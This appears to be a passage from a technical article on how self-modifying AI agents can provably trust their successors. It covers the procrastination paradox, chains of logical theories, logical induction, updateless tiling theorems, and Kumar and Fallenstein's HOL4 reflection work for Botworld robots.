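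A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that at every step the agent presses unless it is certain that it will press at some later step. Since every step is alike, suppose also that it always assigns the same probability $p$ to a later press. If $p$ were below 1, the agent would be certain that $p$ was below 1, by the principle above. It would then be certain that it was going to press at the next step, which would make $p$ equal to 1. So $p$ must be 1, which means the agent is certain at every step that it will press later, and so it never presses.

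Another weakness of the principle is that it describes $P$ from outside. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system can't assign positive probability to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and that they satisfy a version of the principle stated within the system. The system can therefore trust itself too much in the button game and still be unable to endorse a principle that would justify that trust.

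#### The version with reflective oracles

Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices behind self-reflective AIXI, grew out of Christiano's logic and have the same problem. Let $b_i$ be the oracle's probability that agent $i$ or a later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ must press it if $b_{i+1}<1$, but may either press it or not if $b_{i+1}=1$.

If some $b_i$ were below 1, then $b_{i+1}$ would be too, because a press by agent $i+1$ or later is also a press by agent $i$ or later. Agent $i$ would then have to press, making $b_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every $b_i$ must be 1, which means no agent has to press. The oracle can then consistently predict both that each agent will wait and that one of them will press. It could also consistently predict that they will all press, so with oracles the failure is possible but not inevitable.

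### A deadline or a shrinking reward

Suppose now that the button stops working after the third step. No press can come after that, so $b_4=0$ and agent 3 must press. This makes $b_3=1$, which allows agents 1 and 2 to wait:

| Step | Probability of a press after this step | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | may press or wait |
| 2 | 1 | may press or wait |
| 3 | 0 | must press |

With the deadline, the agents can still delay pressing the button, but one of them will press it. The deadline supplies the missing base case, including for agents that use the sequence of theories. To wait at step 3, agent 3 would have to prove that someone will press the button after the deadline, and a consistent theory that includes the deadline cannot prove this. An agent with the full self-trust axiom about itself could still miss the deadline, because its theory is inconsistent and therefore proves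 that waiting is fine even at step 3.

An agent in an endless world could also set its own deadline. For example, it could start a counter at 1,000, reduce it by one each time it waits, and press the button when the counter reaches zero. Since a whole number can't go down forever, the agent would have to press eventually. This works because each successor has one fewer chance to wait than the one before, so the successors are no longer exact copies.

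A shrinking reward removes the paradox in a different way. Suppose a press is worth 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second, 0.81 at the third and so on. If the agent waits, it can get at most 0.9 whatever its successors do, so it should press at once. It can prove this without deciding whether to trust them. The equation for waiting also becomes

$$EU(\hat o,0)=0.9\times EU(\hat o,\pi(\hat o))$$

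If the agent always waits, its value $x$ must satisfy $x=0.9x$. The only solution is 0, which is the right value for never pressing. In the original game the equation was $x=x$, so the agent could keep believing that $x$ was 1. The effect is the same if the agent has a 10% chance at each step of breaking down before it can press, since a press one step later is then also worth 0.9 times as much.

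#### Whether the endless game matters

One commenter on the oracle version doubted that endless deferral could happen in real life, and found it hard to take the paradox seriously because so many reasoning systems fail on infinite problems. Some of those problems have no best option. If pressing after $t$ steps earned $t$ units of reward, it would always be better to wait one more step, but an agent that never pressed would get nothing. In the button game, however, pressing immediately earns the highest possible reward, so the lack of a best option can't explain the agent's failure.

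The same commenter also suggested why the problem might matter after all. A person sees immediately that the agent has to press now. A formal system that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture how people reason about such cases, which is a reason to have less confidence in its other conclusions. The commenter credited this argument to *Vingean Reflection*, a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how agents can reason about their successors. The game is most useful for testing proposed designs. It is easy to build an agent that presses the button if it doesn't have to trust its successors, but Christiano's logic and reflective oracles were candidates for building agents that do, and both failed.

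The oracle post reports Fallenstein's suggestion to allow only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, as with the shrinking reward, and then to prove that the agents act optimally. The post doesn't give such a proof. Its discussion also includes a doubt about whether people's goals are like this. The question is whether a wonderful human civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who answers no has a goal that the restriction would rule out, because however long the civilisation has already survived, most of what they care about still depends on what happens later.

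## Chains of theories that let one agent trust the next

Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving a successor that reasons in the same theory. But the agent may be able to approve one that reasons in a different theory, and that successor may be able to approve its own successor in the same way. How long the chain can get depends on how much each theory trusts the next, meaning how far it proves that the next theory's theorems are true.

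### Stepping down one level at a time

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the simplest chain in 2013, and Fallenstein and Soares adapted it to their own model. Let $T_0$ be ZFC. Each higher theory adds trust in the one below it:

$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\big\{\forall k:\ \Box_{T_n}\varphi(k)\to\varphi(k)\ \text{ for every formula }\varphi\big\}$$

If the parcel robot reasons in $T_7$ and the candidate program reasons in $T_6$, the robot has the self-trust axiom its proof needed. The new program can then install one that reasons in $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites the robot reasons in $T_0$ and can't use the argument again.

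The robot also can't preserve its levels by leaving itself unchanged, because a robot that reasons in $T_7$ can't prove that another day of reasoning in $T_7$ will go well.

An agent that starts at level 1,000 still runs out of levels eventually. It could instead start with a theory that includes every $T_n$ and so trusts them all, but its successor would have to use one particular $T_n$, which has only finitely many levels below it. Logicians can extend the levels past this point with infinite numbers called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps.

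Each step down the chain also loses theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which may then grow many copies of the branch that held the head. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all hydras at once. If $T_0$ is Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC, $T_1$ can prove the general result, because it can prove that Peano arithmetic has a proof for every height and it assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. A successor that reasons in $T_0$ cannot prove the general result.

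The designers have to believe that every theory in the chain is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares derive this from the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual operations of set theory can't reach it from below. If such a cardinal exists, the sets below it form a universe in which ZFC's axioms hold. Everything ZFC proves is true in that universe, so the axioms of $T_1$ hold there, and the same argument works for $T_2$ and every later level. ZFC cannot prove that such a cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent, but assuming one is the usual way to show that ZFC is consistent.

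### An endless chain with limited trust

The levels would never run out if they went up instead of down, with $T_0$ trusting $T_1$, $T_1$ trusting $T_2$ and so on. Each theory's definition refers to the next, but this circularity is harmless because exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition, as Stiennon explains in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. But all the theories have the same form, so $T_0$ can prove that adding one to every index turns a proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$. Since $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, it also trusts itself, and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

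Fallenstein's endless sequence avoids this by making the trust conditional:

$$T_n=\text{Peano arithmetic}+\big[\psi(n)\to T_{n+1}\text{ is consistent}\big]$$

Here $\psi(n)$ means that $n$ does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this is true of every number, and Peano arithmetic can confirm it for any particular $n$ by decoding $n$ and checking. So each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that $\psi$ holds for every number, because that would prove ZFC consistent. The theory $T_0$ can't rule out that the chain breaks somewhere, and this blocks the trick with the indices.

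Fallenstein proves the theories consistent by considering what would happen if the chain did break:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let $n$ be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then $\psi(n)$ is false, the extra axiom of $T_n$ adds nothing, and $T_n$ is just Peano arithmetic. $T_{n-1}$ adds that Peano arithmetic is consistent, $T_{n-2}$ adds that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on back to $T_0$. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent.
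2. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, $T_0$ is consistent". Turned round, this is "if $T_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
3. Suppose $T_0$ really were inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, $T_0$ is too. If any later theory were inconsistent, the theory before it would prove both that it was and that it wasn't, and this would spread back to $T_0$.

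The theories are also sound, because each adds only one axiom to arithmetic and that axiom is true. The proof assumes only that ZFC is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than the descending chain required.

#### Disasters and buttons

Proving that a theory is consistent is enough to trust its theorems of the form "for every $l$, a checkable fact holds". Suppose $T_{n+1}$ proves that for every $l$, the robot crushes no parcel up to time $l$. If this were false, the robot would crush a parcel at some particular time, perhaps step 500. In a computable world, a simulation of the first 500 steps would show this, and $T_{n+1}$ could turn the simulation into a proof, which would make $T_{n+1}$ inconsistent. Since $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, $T_n$ can also prove that the robot never crushes a parcel. The same reasoning covers Fallenstein and Soares's example, "up to time $l$,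 the AI does not destroy the world".

"The agent eventually presses the button" has a different form because it is an existential statement about $l$. If it is false, no finite simulation will show this, since the press could always come later. $T_{n+1}$ could therefore be consistent and still prove the statement when it is false, so $T_n$ can't infer from the consistency of $T_{n+1}$ that the press will come. This means an agent in this chain can't use its successor's proof to justify waiting.

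Adding a deadline can make a goal qualify, as when "the robot eventually sorts every parcel" becomes "the robot sorts every parcel within an hour of its arrival."

Logicians have worked out how far such chains can go. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with showing that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. The same theorem says that Peano arithmetic can never prove that every theory in such a list vouches for the next. Something like Fallenstein's unprovable condition is therefore unavoidable. For stronger kinds of trust, the position is as follows, if a program must be able to list the theories and the theories themselves must be right about statements of the form in question:

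| Form of the trusted statements | Example | Endless chain possible? |
|---|---|---|
| For every $l$, a checkable fact holds | The robot never crushes a parcel | Yes |
| For every $k$ there is an $l$ for which a checkable fact holds | The robot eventually sorts every parcel | Yes |
| There is a $k$ such that for every $l$ a checkable fact holds | After some date, the robot never crushes a parcel | No |

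Pakhomov and Walsh proved the negative result. Łełyk and Walsh found ways around it using sequences that no program can list. If every agent in a chain computes its successor's theory, a program can list the whole chain, so these sequences don't help such agents.

The second row covers the button if one can check whether a press happened at a given step. It doesn't bring back the procrastination paradox, because if an agent waits only when it has proved that a press will come later, and its theory is right about such claims, then a press does come. Some agent in the chain, with limited time to search, must fail to find the proof and will therefore press the button.

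As described earlier, each theory in the chain can trust the next completely only if the theories are unsound. Łełyk and Walsh describe a sequence by Albert Visser in which each theory trusts the next about everything. His theories are all consistent, but they can prove false statements as simple as "this program eventually stops".

Even in Fallenstein's chain, each successor uses a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor. $T_n$ proves everything that $T_{n+1}$ does, and also that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, which $T_{n+1}$ can't prove. But logicians also measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and by that measure the theories can get weaker only finitely many times. Fallenstein conjectured that, by the same measure, they are all as strong as Peano arithmetic.

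#### Putting a reward into the right form

An agent that compares expected utilities seems to need more than this kind of trust, because its target theorem compares two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting solves the problem. Let the weights of successive steps be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let utility at each step lie between 0 and 1. After four steps the remaining weights add up to 1/16, so the rest of the future can add at most that much. Suppose the parcel robot compares a new program with its fallback:

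| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum so far | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | | |
| Utility with the new program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11/16 | 12/16 |
| Utility with the fallback | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6/16 | 7/16 |

The claim that the fallback is at least as good as the new program is false, and four steps are enough to refute it, because the fallback can't get above 7/16 and the new program already has 11/16. In general, with $\gamma_t$ for the weights, $u_t$ for the new program's utility and $v_t$ for the fallback's, the claim that the new program is at least as good is equivalent to

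$$\forall m,m':\quad \sum_{t\le m}\gamma_t u_t+\sum_{t>m}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \sum_{t\le m'}\gamma_t v_t$$

The claim is that, however far one calculates, the most the new program could still be worth is at least what the fallback has already earned. Checking this for any $m$ and $m'$ is a finite calculation, as long as the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights are fractions that a program can compute. So the claim has the form that $T_n$ can trust $T_{n+1}$ to prove. If it is false, a long enough calculation will show it. For example, if the fallback is better by 0.01, eight steps of each sum are enough, since each remainder is at most 1/256.

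The sign $\ge$ is important. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine has to prove that the new program is strictly better. If the robot had to do the same and the two sums were exactly equal, the claim would be false, but no finite calculation would refute it.

Fallenstein and Soares report, without giving details, that this leads to a result like the one for their original model. The robot could keep approving rewrites forever, as long as its goal discounts the future. This discount, which also removes the procrastination paradox, makes the chain usable for rewards.

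### A theory with an unspecified trust level

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had another idea, which they called parametric polymorphism. Every agent uses the same theory $T_\kappa$, which has a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number but almost no information about its value. The theory's special axiom says, for every sentence $\varphi$,

$$\kappa>0\ \to\ \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi\to\varphi[\kappa-1]\big)$$

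where $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with $\kappa-1$ written in place of $\kappa$. So if $\kappa$ is positive, whatever the theory proves is true one level down.

Suppose the parcel robot wants to show that nothing will go wrong for the next $\kappa$ steps. Its successor will also reason in $T_\kappa$ and act only on proofs that nothing will go wrong for $\kappa$ steps after its own action. If $\kappa$ is 0, the robot has nothing to show. If $\kappa$ is positive, the robot can conclude from the axiom that the successor's action is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. The robot can check the present step itself, which makes $\kappa$ steps in all. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, so the theory never has to change.

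The axiom is consistent because it is true whatever whole number $\kappa$ stands for. It is trivially true if $\kappa$ is 0. If all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is 5, then so is everything $T_\kappa$ proves. So when $\kappa$ is 6, everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true with $\kappa-1$ in place of $\kappa$, which is what the axiom says. The same reasoning extends to every whole number. It assumes only that the starting theory is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Since the robot's proof works for every value of $\kappa$, its designers can conclude that nothing will go wrong for any number of steps.

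The robot can't draw that conclusion, because it can't prove that $\kappa$ is positive. If its successor proves a fact of arithmetic that doesn't mention $\kappa$, the robot can infer only "if $\kappa$ is positive, this is true". In the button game, it can't prove that waiting leads to a press within $\kappa$ steps, since $\kappa$ might be 0, so it has to press at once. It is also unclear what $\kappa$ represents in the world, or what it would mean for an agent to believe this theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the theory as proof that agents can keep trusting successors that use the same theory, not as a realistic set of beliefs.

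They ran into the descending chain again when they gave their agents sensors. A parent then has to trust conclusions its child will draw from readings the parent hasn't seen. They used set theory to describe which of the child's beliefs match the world, but each parent then needed a theory one level stronger than its child's. They thought an unspecified level would probably fix this too, but didn't write out a proof. A related technique, model polymorphism, appears in the version of Botworld written inside a proof assistant.

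### Trusting later probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) replaced proof with learned probabilities. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs do, and revises them every day as it computes for longer. The probabilities can be treated as prices, so if a sentence has probability 0.3, a ticket that pays \$1 if the sentence is true costs 30 cents.

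The usual standard for such prices is that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to take the agent's money. Demski and colleagues explain that this is too strict for an agent with limited time, because the bookmaker may profit from logical consequences that the agent hasn't worked out yet. A logical inductor only has to prevent traders with efficient strategies from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

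The self-trust theorem concerns an endless list of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\ldots$ and a threshold $p_n$ for each. Let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big]\ \gtrsim\ p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $I_n$ records whether the inductor's probability for $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is above $p_n$. To avoid paradoxes at the threshold, $I_n$ rises gradually from 0 at $p_n$ to 1 at $p_n+\delta_n$, where the margin $\delta_n$ is positive but can be very small. The sign $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem also requires that a program can compute the sentences, thresholds, margins and later days efficiently.

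For example, suppose an inductor assigns a 50% chance that next month it will give a sentence a probability clearly above 0.9. The theorem then requires it to assign about 45% or more to this happening and the sentence also being true. So if it learned today that it would be at least 90% confident in the sentence next month, it would already be about 90% confident.

This trust doesn't use up any levels, and the inductor never changes its theory. But the theorem is about the long run, so the shortfall may still be large when the robot has to decide about an upgrade. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs. An agent choosing an action needs to know what would happen after each option, including those it is almost certain not to take. It can predict its own behaviour well and still be badly wrong about those options, as Wyeth's agent on the island is when it expects to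 sink if it jumps in.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to get from beliefs to actions by proving that an agent that maximises expected utility would choose to keep doing so. The proof first shows that the agent's later beliefs favour maximising over any other policy, then uses the agent's trust in those beliefs to reach the same conclusion now. This trust has to hold conditional on what the agent does, an assumption the post calls "emphatically false in general". A special condition on the later beliefs would make the assumption workable, but the post leaves open whether logical inductors ever meet it. The post also notes that an agent may have a reason to install a policy just because it doesn't know what the policy will do.

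### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski's work since 2024 starts from this gap. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description from November 2024, he called self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. He wanted to prove a tiling theorem for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which would show that such an agent won't want to replace its own way of deciding. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had pointed out that no such theorem seemed to exist. Demski and colleagues published the first attempt at one in March 2025.

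In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to certain observations. Every such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it doesn't prefer to modify the other.

The simplest theorem is for an agent that picks its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Then for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Botworld's Precommitment game breaks the fairness assumption, because Omega looks at Rob's registers as well as Rob's commands. Demski and colleagues think that every tiling theorem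 needs some assumption of fairness, since an agent could otherwise lose utility simply for staying the same.

They are not satisfied with this theorem, because the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation and so never has to trust a decision it hasn't seen. An earlier version of updateless decision theory is more realistic, because it chooses a response to one observation at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that its other press is red, pressing red earns \$4.50 on average and pressing green only \$1. It may therefore press red twice, although a program that always pressed green would earn more.

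One can simply assume that such traps don't occur, and the theorem then follows easily. Demski and colleagues reject this as a bold and unjustifiable assumption, because the agent would trust itself without reasoning about how it decides. In their most developed theorem, the agent knows that its later action will be the one its decision rule selects, but not which action that is. They also assume that:

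- a self-modification changes the response to only one other observation and can't force further self-modifications,
- forcing a response is worth exactly as much as giving it freely,
- the best response to one observation stays the best when the agent also responds well to another,
- the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can find now.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may still be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule out a pointless rewrite.

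The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to be wrong by up to some amount $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the assumption only once, so the error doesn't grow. No self-modification can therefore look better than the best alternative by more than $\varepsilon$. For example, if a rewrite looks worth 0.83 and leaving the program alone looks worth 0.80, the gap of 0.03 is possible when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 but not when it is 0.02. To rule out every such rewrite, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible self-modifications together. The argument doesn't show that any learner achieves this.

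Demski and colleagues hope to build such a learner from logical induction, but updateless agents rely on their initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything. The researchers suggest that an agent should use its later conclusions, except where ignoring them would benefit it.

They illustrate this with a perfect predictor that flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, but the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent treat the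 results of its own thinking this way.

The other difficulty is that an agent that learns by thinking has to treat its whole set of beliefs as an observation, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has yet assigned one. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences, so that each day's new probabilities count as evidence the inductor can anticipate. His rules still allow an inductor that is certain tomorrow's probabilities will be the same as today's and gives probability zero to every change of mind it actually has. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further rules for long sentences would make a more realistic tiling theorem possible. One such rule, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe each instance of it to the same extent.

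## Botworld inside a proof assistant

The chains of theories that let one agent trust the next began as proofs on paper. Ramana Kumar, a researcher in theorem proving, worked with Fallenstein to find out whether an actual program could use such a chain. In the conference talk *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described the goal as a system that always satisfies some safety property but can otherwise improve itself in any way. Their test case was a Botworld robot that replaces itself with a provably safe robot of the same design.

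The project had a grant of \$36,750. According to the grant record, the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the reason for the work was that existing software for formal reasoning had too little support for self-reference to make solutions worked out on paper easy to build or study. Kumar and Fallenstein never finished the robot, but they did finish a way to get from "this is provable" to "this is true" inside a working proof assistant, the part that Löb's theorem makes hard.

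### Proof assistants and their kernels

Kumar and Fallenstein used HOL4, one of a family of proof assistants (programs for writing and checking formal proofs) that use higher-order logic, or HOL. HOL allows statements about all functions or all sets, as well as all numbers.

Proof assistants are large programs, but users have to trust only the kernel, a small part that carries out the rules of inference. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, but only the kernel can create a theorem. A suggester-verifier agent divides its work in the same way, and users have to trust only the verifier.

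The kernel could still contain a mistake. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues therefore described the rules of HOL inside HOL4 and proved them sound, meaning that every theorem derived from them is true in every model. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical definition in HOL, and proved that this kernel follows the rules.

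This result doesn't by itself show that HOL is consistent, because any statement is trivially true in every model if there are no models. A consistency proof also has to show that a model exists, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this can't be proved within HOL itself. Kumar and colleagues could prove consistency only for HOL without its axiom that something infinite exists.

### The robot and its world in HOL

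In the HOL version of Botworld, the laws of the world are a function that takes one state and returns the next. The robots run CakeML programs instead of the original four-instruction language. This removes the practical objection that nobody could write a theorem prover for a Botworld robot, since a theorem-prover kernel in CakeML already existed. Using CakeML also gives HOL an exact definition of what any robot's program does.

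To compare two actions, a robot needs a definition of what would happen after each, including the one it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent went wrong because a false claim about an action it didn't take counted as true. Kumar and Fallenstein used a "state with a hole", a Botworld state with the robot's proposed action left blank. A function takes this state and an action and returns the resulting observation and state. Each action then has a definite result, whichever one the robot takes.

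At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It runs its default policy, which produces a next program $\pi$ and a command $a$.
2. It runs the suggester on the observation and the default choice. The suggester produces another program $\pi'$, another command $a'$ and a theorem.
3. It checks that the theorem has the right form.
4. It writes $\pi'$ and $a'$ to its registers if the check succeeds, and $\pi$ and $a$ otherwise.

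The theorem has to be

$$u(h(\pi',a'))\ \ge\ u(h(\pi,a))$$

where $h$ fills the hole and $u$ is the utility of the result. If only the kernel can create theorems, the check in step 3 just compares two formulas.

If $\pi'$ is another robot of this design, the first robot meets the Löbian obstacle and needs some form of the self-trust axiom to prove this.

### A copy of HOL inside HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), distinguish two versions of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic they work in, and inner HOL is the copy that Kumar and colleagues had described inside it. If $\varphi$ is a statement of outer HOL, $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the matching formula of inner HOL. They aim to prove in outer HOL that if $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true.

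The practice example is a property $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$, which means "$v$ is not $t+1$". The property $\mathrm{Safe}(t,0)$ holds for every $t$, because adding one to a whole number never gives 0. But $\mathrm{Safe}(t,1)$ fails when $t$ is 0, so it does not hold for every $t$.

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose inner HOL proves $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$. By the soundness theorem, $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is true in every model of inner HOL.
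2. Assume there is a collection $\mu$ large enough to serve as a universe of sets. Use it to build one particular model, in which every inner symbol stands for a copy of the matching outer object. The inner numeral 3 stands for a set that represents 3, and the inner "add one" stands for a function that takes the copy of each number to the copy of the next.
3. Work through $\varphi$ from its smallest parts upwards, proving at each stage that the meaning of the inner expression is the copy of the outer one. At the end, this shows that $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is true in the model exactly when $\varphi$ is true.
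4. Since $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is true in every model, it is true in this one, so $\varphi$ is true.

A program of about 1,800 lines carries out the second and third steps for any $\varphi$ that doesn't mention $\mu$, using about 1,000 lines of prepared proofs. "Proof-producing" in the title means that the program's output is a theorem checked by HOL4's own kernel, so a bug in the program could make it fail but couldn't produce a false theorem. Objects of different types might otherwise end up with the same copy, so the program labels each copy with its type.

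HOL can't supply the model in step 2 by itself. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of $\mu$ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the same kind of infinite size that justified the descending chain of theories. Such a cardinal is uncountable, larger than the number of subsets of any smaller set, and impossible to reach by joining fewer than $\mu$ smaller sets. They proved in HOL4 that such a $\mu$ provides all the set theory the model needs. They acknowledge that a weaker assumption would be enough, but they chose this one because set theorists know it well.

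With $\mathrm{Inacc}(\mu)$ for the assumption that $\mu$ is inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type, the result is

$$\mathrm{Inacc}(\mu)\ \to\ \big(\Box\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner\to\varphi\big)$$

where the box means provability in inner HOL. The program can prove this even when $\varphi$ is false, as with the statement about $\mathrm{Safe}(t,1)$. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the part in brackets depends on an assumption that HOL itself can't establish.

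A second version leaves $v$ as a variable, so one theorem covers every $v$. This matters for a robot because $v$ can be the code number of a candidate program, and nobody knows in advance which candidates the suggester will find.

### Why the assumption works only once

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the next problem with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install updates to itself. Under a simple rule, the system would accept an update only if the update leaves the code for accepting updates unchanged and comes with a proof that it won't overwrite the file before the next update. To verify this system, the designers need to show once that its proof checker is correct and that the statements it proves are true.

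A more general rule would also let an update change that code, provided there is a proof that the new version is safe with whatever update rule it contains. If the new version also accepts updates based on proofs, the proof of its safety has to rely on the conclusions of later proofs being true. The step from provable to true then has to happen inside inner HOL too.

Inner HOL has only the ordinary axioms, which don't include the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. Adding the assumption to the statement, so that the proof shows the update is safe *if* $\mu$ is inaccessible, doesn't work. The statement then mentions $\mu$, which is too big to have a copy inside itself, so the program produces a theorem with the impossible condition that $\mu$ is smaller than $\mu$.

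Using a second collection $\nu$ in the statement avoids this, but we must then assume two inaccessible cardinals in outer HOL, with $\nu$ smaller than $\mu$, and a third generation would require three. This is the same descending chain as before, with cardinals in place of levels. By Gödel's theorem, the outer assumption is always stronger than the inner one.

The proof assistant Nuprl labels each use of its self-trust rule with a level and lets that use rely only on proofs from lower levels. Milawa, another proof assistant, can replace its entire proof checker with a new one, possibly a much faster one, but only if the new checker provably accepts nothing the old one couldn't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could allow a looser rule, under which a new checker needs only a proof that everything it accepts is true.

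### Model polymorphism

Each update must lower the number of cardinals by one, but it also lowers by one the number of future updates that the new version has to justify. Model polymorphism, an idea from Fallenstein and Soares that the 2015 paper implements in HOL4, makes these two decreases cancel out.

Let $\mathrm{LCA}(t)$ mean roughly that there are $t$ inaccessible cardinals, each inside the next. $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$ now means that system $v$, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. The operating system accepts an update $v$ only with a proof of

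$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{LCA}(t)\to\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$$

The proof has to work with $t$ as a variable, so it can't depend on any particular number of cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar's program then proves, in outer HOL, that if such a proof exists,

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{LCA}(t+1)\to\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$$

The designers can use this to verify the first system, $v_0$:

1. They check in the ordinary way that $v_0$ behaves safely until its first update, which is $\mathrm{Safe}(0,v_0)$.
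2. For a run of $t+1$ updates, they assume $\mathrm{LCA}(t+1)$. Whatever update $v$ the system installs, it has the required proof about $v$, so $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$ holds.
3. The system is therefore safe up to the first update and for $t$ updates after it, which is $\mathrm{Safe}(t+1,v_0)$.
4. Together, these steps show that $\mathrm{LCA}(t)\to\mathrm{Safe}(t,v_0)$ for every $t$.

This last statement has exactly the form that $v_0$ demands of its updates. An update that keeps the general rule can therefore come with a proof that follows the same four steps. For a run of three updates, the assumptions work out like this:

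| Version | Updates still to come | Nested cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | 3 | 3 |
| $v_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $v_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v_3$ | 0 | 0 |

The number 3 appears in none of the proofs, so the same proofs also cover a run of three million updates.

The variable $t$ serves the same purpose as $\kappa$ in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theory with an unspecified trust level, but here it has a clear mathematical meaning. The limitation is also the same, since no version can prove outright that its updates will be safe, only that they will be safe if enough cardinals exist. The designers have to assume, for every $t$, that these cardinals exist. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinity that set theorists quite often assume. If these assumptions were contradictory, the theorem about the operating system would still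 be valid, but it would no longer guarantee anything.

### What they finished

Fallenstein and Kumar completed the logical part. They checked the reflection theorems in HOL4, including the one for model polymorphism, and released the code that generates them. By 2017, they had also expressed Botworld's laws in HOL and set out the robot's four steps.

They acknowledged in the talk that they had no theorem showing that a particular robot could approve a successor of its own design. The original proposal was to build such a robot, and the "eventual project" was to find out how far theorem-proving technology was from being able to build it. They concluded that it looked possible but would take about four more person-years, far more than a grant of \$36,750 pays for. More than 25 person-years had already gone into the tools it relied on.

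In an interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar said that in retrospect the attempt was a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would take. He also thought that logical inductors, which use learned probabilities, might offer a satisfying alternative.

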